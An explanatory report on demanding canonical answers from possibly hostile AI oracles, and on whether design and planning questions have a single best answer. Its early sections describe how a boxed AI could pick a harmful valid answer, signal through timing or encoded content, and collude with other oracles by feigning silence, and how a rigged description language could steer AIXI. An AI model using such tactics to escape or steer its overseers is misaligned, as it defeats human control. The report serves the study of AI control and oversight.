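# Demanding canonical answers to open-ended design and planning questions: what it costs in usefulness

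## Why would anyone demand a single canonical answer from an AI?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system restricted to answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a short encyclopedia entry, attributes the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People keep returning to the design because it could provide answers from a very capable system without letting that system act in the world. Some of this research assumes that the oracle is hostile. The asker then writes down in advance what an acceptable answer must satisfy, and a simple program discards any answer that fails. But if many different answers would pass, the AI still chooses among them. A few researchers have proposed removing that choice by accepting only one answer, which the question determines before the AI responds.

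Demanding a single canonical answer could conceivably work in mathematics. It is much less clear whether it can work for design and planning (where to put a fire station, how to lay out a circuit, how to structure a program), or how much usefulness would be lost if it did. Nobody has tried it on an untrusted superhuman system, so the evidence comes from argument, small worked models, tests of AI coding systems and the record of human institutions.

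### What a checker leaves open

Restricting an AI to answering questions does not make it harmless, because people act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a deliberately pessimistic model in which an oracle picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one leads to the oracle's release, such as a bribe, a threat, or an innocent-looking answer with the right side effects. If the oracle's goal is to get out and it can find that output, it will choose it.

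A checking program shortens the list, and Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, shows what such a program can and can't guarantee. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explains that Lean checks whether a proof fits the statement it came with, but not whether the statement captures what anyone meant. The lecturer's example is a theorem named "primes are odd" with an extra hypothesis that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is trivially true and Lean accepts it.

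The rest of this report uses the following terms. The *answerer* is whoever proposes an answer, in this case the AI. The *specification* is the written list of conditions an answer must meet, and the *checker* is the trusted program that accepts or rejects answers against that list. The *valid set* is all the answers the checker would accept, and *discretion* is the answerer's freedom to choose among them. A *canonical answer* is the one answer determined by the question and a rule fixed in advance, whoever is answering.

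A small planning problem shows how these fit together. Six towns, numbered 1 to 6, lie on a ring road, ten minutes apart. The county can afford two ambulance stations and wants every town within ten minutes of one. This is a set-covering problem, which the MIT textbook section *Set-Covering Problems* represents as a table with one row for each possible site, one column for each place that needs service, and a 1 wherever the site reaches the place in time. The planner looks for the fewest rows that together put at least one 1 in every column. Here each row has three 1s, for the town itself and its two neighbours. Two rows supply six 1s, just enough to fill six columns if the rows don't overlap, so the stations must be on opposite sides of the ring. Three of the fifteen possible pairs work: {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6}.

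Those three are the only valid answers, and the checker has no basis for choosing among them. Residents may care a good deal which one is chosen, because a town with a station gets an ambulance almost immediately while its neighbours wait ten minutes. An answerer with some interest in town 5 can propose {2,5} every time, and nobody could fault that answer under the specification.

In the ambulance case, that abuse is mild. The general worry is about larger sets of valid answers that include harmful ones. Suppose the set has N members, and m of them would do serious harm in a way the specification doesn't mention. A selection rule unrelated to the harm will pick a harmful member about m times in N. A hostile answerer who can recognise the harmful members will pick one every time, provided m is at least 1. If only one valid design in a billion has a hidden second purpose, this answerer will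 still choose it, though the rule almost certainly would not.

Discretion also adds up across answers. Choosing among three placements conveys only about 1.6 bits of information, but a county with twenty such ring roads has about 3.5 billion valid overall plans. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same problem for a "low-bandwidth oracle", which may only pick from a short list of outputs that its designers believe to be safe. If the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer, they might ask two oracles for half each. This isn't safe unless they can verify and settle the first half before asking for the second, because two harmless halves can make a harmful whole. A short list limits the discretion in each answer, while a canonical answer is meant to eliminate it.

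### Extracting the first proof

The remedy goes back at least to Paul Christiano's post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* on the forum LessWrong (December 2010). He imagined a genie far cleverer than all human scientists, bent on destroying civilisation, and stuck in a bottle behind a filter. The bottle's owner can either release the genie into another world or destroy it, and the genie cares more about which of these happens than about doing harm. The owner wants, say, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had in 2010.

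Christiano argued that the filter can't let through just any valid proof, since a valid proof could still contain an encoded threat. So the filter reveals only one bit, whether the genie has produced a valid proof, and reveals it after exactly ten minutes so that the genie can't signal through timing. The owner asks one genie for a proof of length 1, a fresh genie for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then works out the text bit by bit, asking for a proof of that length that begins with 0, then, if there is none, one that begins with 1, then one that begins with 10, and so on. This takes roughly two questions per bit and produces the shortest proof the genies could find, and the alphabetically earliest of that length.

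On the ring road, the procedure takes four yes-or-no questions. The asker first asks whether there is a valid placement with a station in town 1, and the answer is yes. The asker then asks whether the other station can go in town 2, town 3 or town 4, one at a time, and the answers are no, no and yes. This gives the asker {1,4} without letting an answerer propose a placement.

Christiano thought the genie had no influence over which solution came out, in a sense he admitted was hard to formalise. He did not think this made every solution safe. If nearly all cancer cures also wiped out humanity, the shortest one probably would too (m close to N, in the terms above). The procedure only stops the genie from seeking out a harmful solution. A commenter, jimrandomh, described the danger more sharply than the post does, writing that an AI left to choose gives an answer that is "correct, honest, and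 maximally poisonous to you".

The scheme's weak point is that a genie can fake a no by keeping quiet, and only the threat of destruction discourages it. It can't fake a yes, because the filter has to see a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, objected in the comments that the genies might coordinate without communicating, each predicting what the others would do. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, suggested they might coordinate on the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message, staying silent on everything before it. In the ambulance case, answerers who prefer {2,5} need only stay silent when the asker brings up town 1. The asker then records {2,5} as the first valid placement without knowing that anything went wrong. With six towns, someone could check all fifteen pairs by hand, but nobody could check every possible proof of ten million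 characters.

Christiano replied at length that each genie wants its own release above all, so none would sacrifice itself for the others. He later gave up this argument and added the line "This scheme doesn't work at all" to the post. From the exchange, he seems to have withdrawn the claim that threats would keep the genies honest. The idea that an answerer with only one acceptable answer has nothing to choose still holds despite the objection, if the asker can find another way to confirm the "no" answers.

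### Proving that an answer is the first one

A more general version of the idea appeared in 2022, using proofs instead of threats. It covers any problem whose solutions come with a certificate, which is evidence that a checker can verify quickly, such as the proof of a theorem or the plan itself in a planning problem. The asker requests the shortest certificate, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short, and the AI must prove that no valid certificate comes before it in that order. Only one certificate can pass, so the AI cannot choose which one to give.

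The tool for this is the interactive proof, an exchange in which a powerful and untrusted prover convinces a much weaker verifier that something is true. The verifier asks partly random questions that a liar would very probably get wrong. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, had already worked out what it means for such an exchange to yield a canonical answer. For every input x that has a solution there must be one particular solution, s(x), that meets two conditions:

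- some prover gets the verifier to output s(x) with probability at least 2/3;
- every prover, however malicious, leaves the verifier with either s(x) or no output at all, again with probability at least 2/3.

Repeating the exchange can make the chance of error as small as desired. The second condition is the one that matters when the answerer is hostile, because it means the answerer can bring about only the canonical answer or no answer.

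Nothing, however, remains available. An answerer can still decline, and a well-chosen refusal may steer what the asker does next.

One drawback is that proving that a solution comes first is harder than proving that it is a solution. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a prover can establish that a solution is alphabetically first in an exchange whose number of rounds grows with the size of the problem, but probably not in a short one. They show that if a prover could establish a canonical solution in a constant number of rounds for even one NP-complete problem, a large part of complexity theory's standard picture (the "polynomial hierarchy") would collapse, which most specialists don't expect. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a checker can verify quickly. They include set covering, so this result applies to the ambulance problem on an arbitrary road map. For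 some easier problems, which a computer can already solve in reasonable time, *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives protocols in which confirming the canonical solution takes far less work than finding one.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) continues the research on checking a single untrusted AI in this way. It extends interactive proofs to computations that consult a source outside the mathematics, such as human judgment or the web. One of its settings requires the result to stay the same when a small fraction of the source's replies are wrong. This requirement may matter for design questions, which are hard to answer without human judgment.

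### The same answer every time

Switching off an AI's randomness can't replace the demand for a canonical answer. A deterministic answerer always gives the same output to the same question, but that output can still embody somebody's choice. Suppose one planning program always returns {2,5} because its maker owns land in town 5, while a rival's program always returns {3,6}. Swapping one program for the other reveals the choice, because an answer isn't canonical if changing the answerer can change which answer is accepted.

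*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. The paper requires that two identical queries give identical results, with no memory carried over between them. Separately, it sets the stronger requirement that each query have only one valid probability, on the grounds that several equally correct answers would give a hidden agent inside the system "degrees of freedom" with which to influence the world. Christiano raised the same worry fifteen years earlier about a quite different design.

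### Where a single answer can come from

A tie-break rule can supply a single canonical answer. "Take the placement with the lowest town number" gives every answerer {1,4}, although the result then depends partly on how the towns were numbered.

Added constraints can also produce a single answer. If one station has to be in town 3, next to the hospital, only {3,6} is left. Real specifications already contain such constraints. *Approximation Algorithms for Emergency Vertex Cover with Few Stations and Fault-Tolerant Coverage* (2026) mentions service standards, limits on the number of facilities and backup coverage as long-standing features of these models. But constraints don't always leave exactly one answer. If the county wants backup, with two different stations able to reach each town within ten minutes, two stations aren't enough. Four are, but three four-station layouts again tie.

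Constraints can also be arbitrary. In a faster version of his scheme, Christiano proposed adding random conditions that each rule out about half of all candidate proofs. If N proofs are valid, k such conditions leave about N/2^k of them, so the asker raises k until only one remains. He estimated that this would take about 80 questions for a proof a trillion characters long. He conceded to a commenter that this version selects a random valid proof rather than the alphabetically first one.

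Some questions have a single correct answer, and the Scientist AI is supposed to answer only questions of this kind. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the latest version of the proposal, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want the system's outputs to depend on its prior assumptions, model class and data, and never on the effects of giving the answer. Given a prior and a body of data, an event normally has just one correct probability. The 2025 paper describes two exceptions. The probability of something given an impossible condition is zero divided by zero, so any number would count as correct. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, in which case several forecasts may each come true if the AI announces them, and the AI in effect picks one.

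In the ring road example, the question of how many stations the county needs also has one answer by nature. One station reaches only three towns, but two, in towns 1 and 4, reach them all. So the answer is two, however the towns are numbered, but there are three answers to where the stations should go.

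## Do design and planning questions have one best answer waiting to be found?

When several answers pass the check, as the three ambulance placements did, either a best answer exists and the specification omits what makes it best, or several answers are acceptable and no criterion, written or unwritten, makes one of them best.

Anyone who wants a canonical answer to a design or planning question needs to know whether a single best answer exists. If it does, a good enough specification would single it out, and the answer would be both unique and good. If it doesn't, the asker's needs won't narrow the options to one, however carefully they are specified, and some other criterion will have to.

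### Good enough answers and wicked problems

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in the 1950s that real decision-makers rarely look for the best option. They set a standard and search until something meets it. He called this satisficing. He and James March compared it to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with instead of the sharpest one. A checker satisfices by design, since it accepts any answer that meets its standard.

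Simon argued for satisficing mostly because knowledge and time are limited. The best option may well exist but not be worth the search, so satisficing in his sense is compatible with the first view. Some philosophers go further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in 2025, describes satisficers who think that being "good enough" can by itself justify a choice, even when something better is available.

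In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Simon describes a well-structured problem as one with a definite test for proposed solutions and a mechanical way of applying it. An architect starting on a house has neither. The conditions emerge during the work, as a sketch of the kitchen raises a question about the stairs, or the client sees a drawing and remembers something they forgot to mention. Simon thought the architect gradually turns the job into a series of well-structured problems. This is a fairly hopeful view of specifications in general, but it poses a problem for canonical answers, because the asker has to fix the conditions before seeing any proposals, when they know least about what they want.

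The planning theorists Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, were more pessimistic. They contrasted the "tame" problems of science and engineering with the "wicked" problems of public policy, such as where to put a freeway. Unlike a chess player, who can tell when the game is won, a planner facing a wicked problem has no rule for when to stop, and does so when money, time or patience runs out. The solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. Planners also have no complete list of possible solutions to search, and the way they explain the problem determines what kind of solution will look sensible.

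Rittel and Webber argued that because people in a society hold many different values, there is no undisputed public good for a plan to maximise, so it makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". A specification is a set of such qualifications. Once somebody has imposed one, an optimum may exist, but only relative to that specification.

This is an argument about social policy, without measurements to support it, and it fits some design problems better than others. Laying out a circuit within a fixed area and power budget is much closer to chess than to siting a freeway. But someone still had to decide how much extra battery life would justify a thicker phone.

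### When cost and speed disagree

Much of the difficulty already appears with two measurable goals and no disagreement about the facts. Suppose a region is choosing between five designs for a rail link (the figures are invented):

| Design | Cost | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| A | €400 million | 60 minutes |
| B | €500 million | 50 minutes |
| C | €600 million | 52 minutes |
| D | €700 million | 40 minutes |
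| E | €1,000 million | 35 minutes |

Design C is out because B is both cheaper and faster. None of the other four is both cheaper and faster than another. These four form the Pareto front, the set of options where doing better on one goal means doing worse on another.

To choose one of the four designs, the region has to decide how much a saved minute is worth. Moving from A to B costs €10 million for each minute saved, from B to D €20 million, and from D to E €60 million. So A is best if a minute is worth less than €10 million, B if it is worth between €10 million and €20 million, D if it is worth between €20 million and €60 million, and E if it is worth more.

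On the first view, the region has such a rate but hasn't written it down, while on the second, it may not have one. After much discussion, the councillors might be able to say only that a minute is worth between €15 million and €30 million. That rules out A and E, but B wins at the bottom of the range and D at the top.

### The small-improvement argument

It is tempting to conclude that B and D must be equally good. Philosophers have an argument against this, which the Stanford entry traces back to the 1950s. Its best-known example comes from Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Ruth Chang named it the small-improvement argument and gave it a general form:

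1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either, because anything better than A would then also be better than B.

In Raz's case, a legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career but doesn't seem better than the clarinet. The same is true of the rail link. If the contractor cuts €5 million from the price of B, the new version is better than the old one. But choosing D over it now costs €20.5 million a minute, which is still inside the councillors' range, so neither option is better. If B and D had been equally good, any discount would have made B better than D.

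Two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. Some philosophers also call such options *incomparable*, while others keep that word for pairs that stand in no positive relation at all. Chang uses the word in the second way and thinks that many hard cases are comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be equally creative. She argues that they are still comparable. Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and if that sculptor improved in small steps to Michelangelo's level, no single step could make the comparison with Mozart impossible.

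People who doubt that incommensurability exists have two main replies. The first appeals to ignorance: one career may really be better, and the person choosing may not know enough to see it. This is the purest form of the view that a best answer is waiting to be found. It's hard to refute, because not knowing which career is better would feel the same as neither being better. Derek Parfit held instead that some comparisons would remain imprecise even for someone who knew all the facts.

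The second reply, which John Broome has defended most prominently, is that "better" is vague. It may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and counting hairs doesn't settle whether a borderline man is bald. On this account, it is neither true nor false that B is better than D. Incommensurability is the stronger claim that "B is better" and "D is better" are both false.

Broome argued that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist. If the price of B falls euro by euro until B is clearly better than D, presumably no exact price marks the change, so at some prices it will be false that D is better but not quite false that B is. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that in such a case B simply is better. But that eliminates the borderline cases, so incommensurability would need a sharp boundary, which hardly anyone believes it has. He preferred to keep vagueness and drop incommensurability.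 Several philosophers have published counterexamples to the principle, and these weaken his case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They don't undermine the simpler argument that vagueness certainly exists and may be enough to explain the examples of apparent incommensurability.

This dispute matters less to someone writing a specification than one might expect, because on all three views the asker's own judgment can't narrow the options to a single design. Even if the ignorance reply is right and a superhuman answerer knows that D is better, the answerer can't demonstrate this to a checker that compares D only with the written conditions. If "better" is vague, each way of making it precise gives its own winner, and somebody has to choose which way to use. If the options are incommensurable, there was no winner to find.

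### Optimal and maximal

The economist Amartya Sen separated two standards that people often treat as one. In a later essay, *Reason and Justice*, he calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. The same options meet both standards when every pair can be ranked, but when some pairs can't be, an option can be maximal without being optimal.

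Gray's lecture slides in *Optimization and Maximization* illustrate the distinction between optimal and maximal options with three choices: saving a human life, winning a sum of money, and winning a slightly larger sum. Someone may prefer the larger sum to the smaller but be unable to rank saving the life against either. No option is then optimal, because none is at least as good as both the others. Saving the life and winning the larger sum are both maximal, because no option is better than either of them, while the smaller sum is ruled out because the larger one is better.

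A checker that accepts only optimal designs will reject everything whenever the leading candidates are incommensurable, including designs the asker would have been glad to have. If it accepts maximal designs instead, it will usually accept several, leaving the answerer free to choose among them. Sen thought maximality was enough for a rational choice, partly because people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging, as he observed in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). For example, a region may need a railway before its councillors agree on what a minute of travel time is worth.

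Maximality has a known weakness when choices come in sequence. Suppose the region has adopted D, and each year a hostile answerer may propose a replacement. The checker rejects a new plan only if it is worse than the current one at every rate between €15 million and €30 million a minute. B passes because it beats D at €15 million. The next year the answerer proposes a 40-minute line for €790 million. It costs €29 million for each minute it saves over B, so it beats B at €30 million and also passes. The region now has the same journey time as under D but has lost €90 million, even though each step was defensible. Philosophers discuss the same problem using the example of a person who moves from law to music and then back to a worse job in law. The checker can prevent this here by comparing each proposal with every plan still available, not just the current one, since D beats the €790 million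 line at any rate.

Sometimes the choice among the remaining options doesn't matter. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discuss such cases in *Picking and Choosing* (1977), which Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, credits with shaping his whole career. They say people choose when they decide for reasons and pick when they are strictly indifferent. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a row of identical soup cans in a supermarket. A shopper has no reason to take the third can over the fourth, and one who insisted on finding a reason could never decide.

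A rule such as "always take the leftmost can" does the shopper no harm, but it's less obvious that the same rule would be harmless for lawyers and clarinettists. The small-improvement argument provides a rough test of when such a rule is harmless. If one can becomes a cent cheaper, a shopper who was truly indifferent will choose it. But if a modest discount changes nobody's mind, as with the rail link, the options differ in ways that people care about, even though nobody can say which is better.

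### What a few percent of extra cost buys

Energy planning is one of the few fields where researchers have measured how much the nearly best designs differ from each other. Their models calculate how many wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and power lines to build, and where, to meet demand at the lowest cost. Since about 2010, a growing number of modellers have also looked for different designs that cost almost the same, using a method called modelling to generate alternatives.

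In this method, the modeller first finds the lowest possible cost, then sets a cost limit, for example 105% of that minimum. The computer then searches the plans within the limit for the one with the least onshore wind, the one with the most, the one with the fewest power lines, and so on. Because these models are linear, any total between the least and the most is also achievable.

Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, looked for alternatives to the cheapest plan for a fully renewable European electricity system. They divided Europe into 100 regions and simulated a year in two-hour steps. The cheapest plan cost €246 billion a year and drew about 24% of its electricity from onshore wind, 55% from offshore wind and 16% from solar. Allowing costs to rise by 0.5%, or about €1.2 billion a year, let onshore wind capacity vary by roughly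 200 gigawatts in either direction and offshore wind capacity by 150. For 1% more than the cheapest plan, Europe could cut its solar capacity by a third. It could eliminate onshore wind for 4% more, offshore wind for 7.5% more, or solar for 10% more, but not all three at once.

Later models with different technologies show similar breadth. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, modelled Europe's electricity with one region for each of 34 countries, kept gas turbines in the mix, and allowed 5% above the lowest cost:

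| Technology | Least | Most |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 236 GW | 535 GW |
| Near-shore offshore wind | 49 GW | 159 GW |
| Floating offshore wind | 0 GW | 78 GW |
| Fixed solar panels | 184 GW | 1,290 GW |
| Sun-tracking solar panels | 0 GW | 964 GW |
| Gas turbines | 220 GW | 366 GW |
| Batteries | 0 GWh | 2,336 GWh |
| Hydrogen storage | 0 TWh | 164 TWh |

Each row assumes that everything else adjusts to suit it, so a planner can't pick freely from every row. Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2022), in *Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality*, show how the options interact. They generated 441 designs for Europe's entire energy system, including heating, transport and industry, all within 10% of the lowest cost and none needing imported energy. Some used all the available biofuel and others almost none. Electricity supplied anywhere from 4% to 100%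 of heating. But the designs with little biofuel needed a lot of electric heating and had to charge cars when power was available. The trade-offs again form a Pareto front, with nine goals instead of two. Each goal is to keep low a feature that some group might want to limit, and at most four of the nine features could be near their lowest values together.

The upper ends of these ranges probably exaggerate how much choice planners have. Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, studied an industrial energy system in Germany and found that much of the ranges' width came from surplus capacity, which was added to other equipment and hardly used. Some of the panels in a plan with 1,290 gigawatts of solar may also be spare. The lower ends are more informative, because a system without onshore wind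 has to get its power in some other way, which makes it a really different system.

Some features hardly vary. In the 2019 model, even a plan costing 10% more than the cheapest needed over 500 gigawatts of wind power of one kind or another, some hydrogen storage and new power lines. Lombardi, Pickering and colleagues (2020) found in *Policy Decision Support for Renewables Deployment through Spatially Explicit Practically Optimal Alternatives* that Italy needed more solar power but could put its wind farms in various places.

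### Why the cheapest plan has little authority

The cheapest plan looks like an ideal canonical answer. It is usually unique in a model of this kind, although *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* points out that power-system models can have several exact optima. It's also easy to check. For a linear model, a checker can confirm that no cheaper plan exists by verifying a compact proof instead of repeating the search.

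The cheapest plan's lead over the alternatives is far smaller than the errors in the model. In *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems*, Neumann and Brown (2021) reran their analysis with a range of published forecasts for the price of wind, solar and storage, solving over 50,000 versions of the problem. The lowest possible cost moved between €160 billion and €220 billion a year depending on the forecast. A lead of 0.5% means very little compared with that spread, and they warn that single least-cost results give "a false sense of exactness". In 90% of the cost scenarios, Europe could still build anything from about 100 to 1,000 gigawatts of solar and stay within 8% of the minimum cost.

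Better forecasts would narrow the uncertainty about prices, as the first view implies, but the models also leave out things that have no agreed price, such as how much people mind a nearby wind farm. One region might willingly pay 4% more to avoid onshore turbines, while its neighbour might find that unreasonable. Governments also don't seem to treat the lowest-cost plan as binding. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025) cites a retrospective study in which the United Kingdom's actual choices deviated from the cost optimum by 9–24%, well beyond most of the margins above.

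Following the optimum exactly can also be expensive. Schricker and colleagues took investment plans that were each the cheapest for one assumed future of energy and carbon prices, and tested them in other futures. In the worst case, such a plan cost 30.9% more than the best plan for that future. A plan designed to do tolerably well in every future, though not necessarily the cheapest in any, cost at most 2.2% more.

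## Can a rule pick one answer without being arbitrary?

If the asker's judgment can't narrow the options to one design, a rule has to, and ideally there would be a reason for that rule. The ambulance problem shows how hard it can be to find one. Suppose the county renumbers its towns, so that town 1 becomes town 2 and so on, with town 6 becoming town 1. The list of roads doesn't change. Town 1 is still next to town 2, town 2 is still next to town 3, and every drive still takes ten minutes.

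A rule that works only from this list has to give the same answer both times, say {1,4}. But the towns now numbered 1 and 4 are the old towns 6 and 3, so the stations have moved even though only the names have changed. The same would happen with {2,5} or {3,6}, because the renumbering shifts all three placements. So no rule that ignores the names can pick one of them.

### One symmetrical case is enough

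Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves this for tie-breaks in general. A tie-breaking rule ranks a group of players, some of whom are tied in the standings, and may use further information such as match results, ballots or a network. The rule is anonymous if renaming the players changes only the names in its ranking. If even one possible input stays the same under a renaming that puts one player in another's place, no anonymous rule can produce a ranking without ties for every input.

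To prove this, suppose the renaming turns Ann into Bob, Bob into Carol and Carol into Ann, and the rule ranks Ann above Bob. The renaming leaves the input unchanged, so it must leave the ranking unchanged too. But renaming "Ann above Bob" gives "Bob above Carol", and renaming again gives "Carol above Ann". Together, these three rankings put Ann above herself. Starting with Bob above Ann leads to the same contradiction.

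In practice, this can happen when three football teams beat each other in a circle by the same margin and have identical results against everyone else. No statistic computed from those results can separate them, so leagues draw lots. Feys lists four ways to handle such a tie: leave it standing, use the names, randomise, or bring in outside information. Wimbledon chose the last option after a 2010 match reached 70–68 in the final set. It introduced a short playoff at 12–12, in effect a separate contest that adds information the match record lacked.

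Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they try to put every input in a standard position before a model processes it. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) points out that no function can do this consistently for symmetrical inputs, and describes a looser requirement that lets the result differ by one of the input's own symmetries.

Real road maps are rarely as symmetrical as the ring, so a rule that ignores names can often pick a placement, but it may not be a good one. Suppose a bypass cuts the drive between towns 1 and 2 to six minutes. The same three placements are valid, but they are no longer equally fast. The drives to the four towns without a station add up to 36 minutes with {1,4} or {2,5}, and 40 with {3,6}. The map still has a mirror symmetry, which swaps town 1 with 2, 3 with 6, and 4 with 5. This swaps the two faster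 placements with each other and leaves {3,6} unchanged. A rule that ignores names therefore can't choose between the two faster placements, and can only select {3,6}, the slowest.

### Boards, ballots and criteria

A county could try to avoid the problem by letting a board vote, since voters' preferences are outside information and may well favour one placement. But voting has its own symmetry problem, which arises even with two voters and two options.

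*Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives the standard proof that a rule cannot always pick one option while treating voters alike and options alike. In the proof, one voter prefers A to B, the other prefers B to A, and the rule picks A. If we swap the names of the options, a rule that treats the options alike must pick B. But the swap only exchanges the two ballots, so a rule that treats the voters alike must still pick A.

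Hervé Moulin worked out in 1983 when this conflict arises. No rule can treat voters alike, treat options alike and always name a single winner if the number of options is a divisor of the number of voters other than 1, or a sum of such divisors, with repeats allowed. Otherwise, such a rule exists. For the three ambulance placements, a board of seven can have such a rule, but a board of nine can't, because 3 divides 9. Six voters choosing among five options can't have one either, because 2 and 3 divide 6 and add up to 5. Moulin left the result as a problem for readers, with hints, and *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) gives a proof.

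Even where an even-handed rule exists, it may have to make bad choices. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) cites a stricter condition, also due to Moulin, for rules that never choose an option if every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Such a rule exists only if the number of voters is not divisible by any whole number from 2 up to the number of options. Two voters and three options meet the first condition but not the stricter one. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C and the other ranks them B, A, C, then swapping A with B and exchanging the voters leaves the ballots unchanged. Only C is unaffected by the swap, so an even-handed rule has to choose C, which both voters rank last, and the bypass problem recurs.

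Committees usually resolve ties by giving up some even-handedness. Bubboloni and Gori describe the two standard methods as letting one member break ties, which treats voters unequally, and fixing an order of the options in advance, which treats options unequally.

The "voters" can also be criteria. In the rail example, design B ranks above design D on cost but below it on journey time. A rule that uses only these two rankings, and treats both criteria and both designs equally, can't choose between B and D.

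### Alphabetical order and the shortest description

Ordering the valid answers by their labels always breaks the tie, although confirming which one comes first can be very hard on a large problem. But someone chose the labels, and a different choice can change the winner. Six towns can be numbered in 720 ways. If the rule picks the placement with the lowest town number, the placement containing town 1 wins, so each of the three placements wins under 240 of the numberings.

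Which placement comes first in alphabetical order depends on the notation, even if the numbering stays the same. If the county lists the towns that get stations, the placements are written 14, 25 and 36, and {1,4} comes first. If it writes six digits, with a 1 for each town that has a station and a 0 for each that doesn't, the placements become 100100, 010010 and 001001, and {3,6} comes first.

"Take the answer with the shortest description" sounds less dependent on such details. Its mathematical form uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Under the *invariance theorem*, for any two suitable general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

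|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This is because a program written in V will also run in U if an interpreter for V comes first, and the interpreter's length is the same for every program. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, and describes this constant length as possibly large but irrelevant for long enough strings.

Andrey Kolmogorov, in a passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), expected "reasonable" languages to agree on a string's complexity, the length of its shortest description, to within hundreds of bits. That is close enough to give a text as long as *War and Peace* a practically definite complexity. But a tie-break compares strings whose shortest descriptions may differ by only a few bits, so the choice of language could put any of them first.

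It is also easy to rig a language on purpose. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller describes putting a 1 in front of every program in an ordinary language, then adding one new program, a single 0, which prints a string of your choice. If that string is {2,5}, then {2,5} has a one-bit description and everything else has a longer one. The two languages still agree closely by Kolmogorov's standard. The invariance theorem holds with a small constant, because the shortest description of {2,5} shrinks by at most its original length, perhaps a few dozen bits, and those of other strings grow by one bit.

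Someone inspecting the language would probably notice a million-bit bridge design written into it, but might miss a subtler change, such as a shorter command for a component that only one of the leading designs uses.

Müller tried to rule out unnatural languages on the idea that they should be hard to imitate. A random walk among computers imitating one another would then spend most of its time on the natural ones. This doesn't work for the set of all computers, because the walk never settles into stable long-run frequencies. Müller concluded that any such attempt will leave some ambiguity, since one can always rename the objects that the strings describe. This is close to the problem with the ring road. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the related point that choosing a reference computer amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, so "shortest" and "alphabetically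 first" both depend on how someone decided to write things down.

The choice of description language can have much worse consequences than a misplaced ambulance. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. They showed that an adversary who chooses the language can make AIXI follow almost any computable course of action. The adversary picks a language that gives a very short description to a world where any departure from that course means zero reward forever. AIXI then stays on the course unless it expects very little reward from it.

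### Splitting ten units

Other rules have a rationale that doesn't depend on labels. One of the most common is to choose the least-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squares. This tends to avoid extremes, and it gives a single answer whenever the valid set is closed and *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two valid answers contains only valid answers. If two answers tied for the smallest sum, the point halfway between them would also be valid and would have a smaller sum. The same argument rules out ties for any *strictly convex* objective, one whose value halfway between two points is always below the average of its values at those points.

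Suppose a planner has to split 10 units of a resource between two sites, with x going to one and y to the other. Minimising x + y doesn't single out a split, because every split adds up to 10. Minimising x² + y² gives (5, 5).

Now suppose the planner measures y in units half the size. The number for y doubles, so the sum of squares becomes x² + 4y². With x = 10 − y, this is smallest at (8,2), where it is 80, compared with 125 at (5,5). The first site now gets four times as much as the second because of a change of units.

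In general, if the new unit is 1/k of the old one, the rule gives y = 10/(1 + k²). A planner who is free to choose the units can therefore get any split that leaves something for both sites.

Sometimes the scale comes from the problem itself. Let x and y be electric currents in two parallel wires. The power a wire wastes as heat is its resistance times the square of the current, so if the second wire has four times the resistance of the first, the total waste is proportional to x² + 4y². For a total current of 10, the split (8,2) wastes the least, and the 4 is the ratio of the wires' resistances. If x were euros and y were minutes, someone would have to set that factor by deciding how much a minute is worth.

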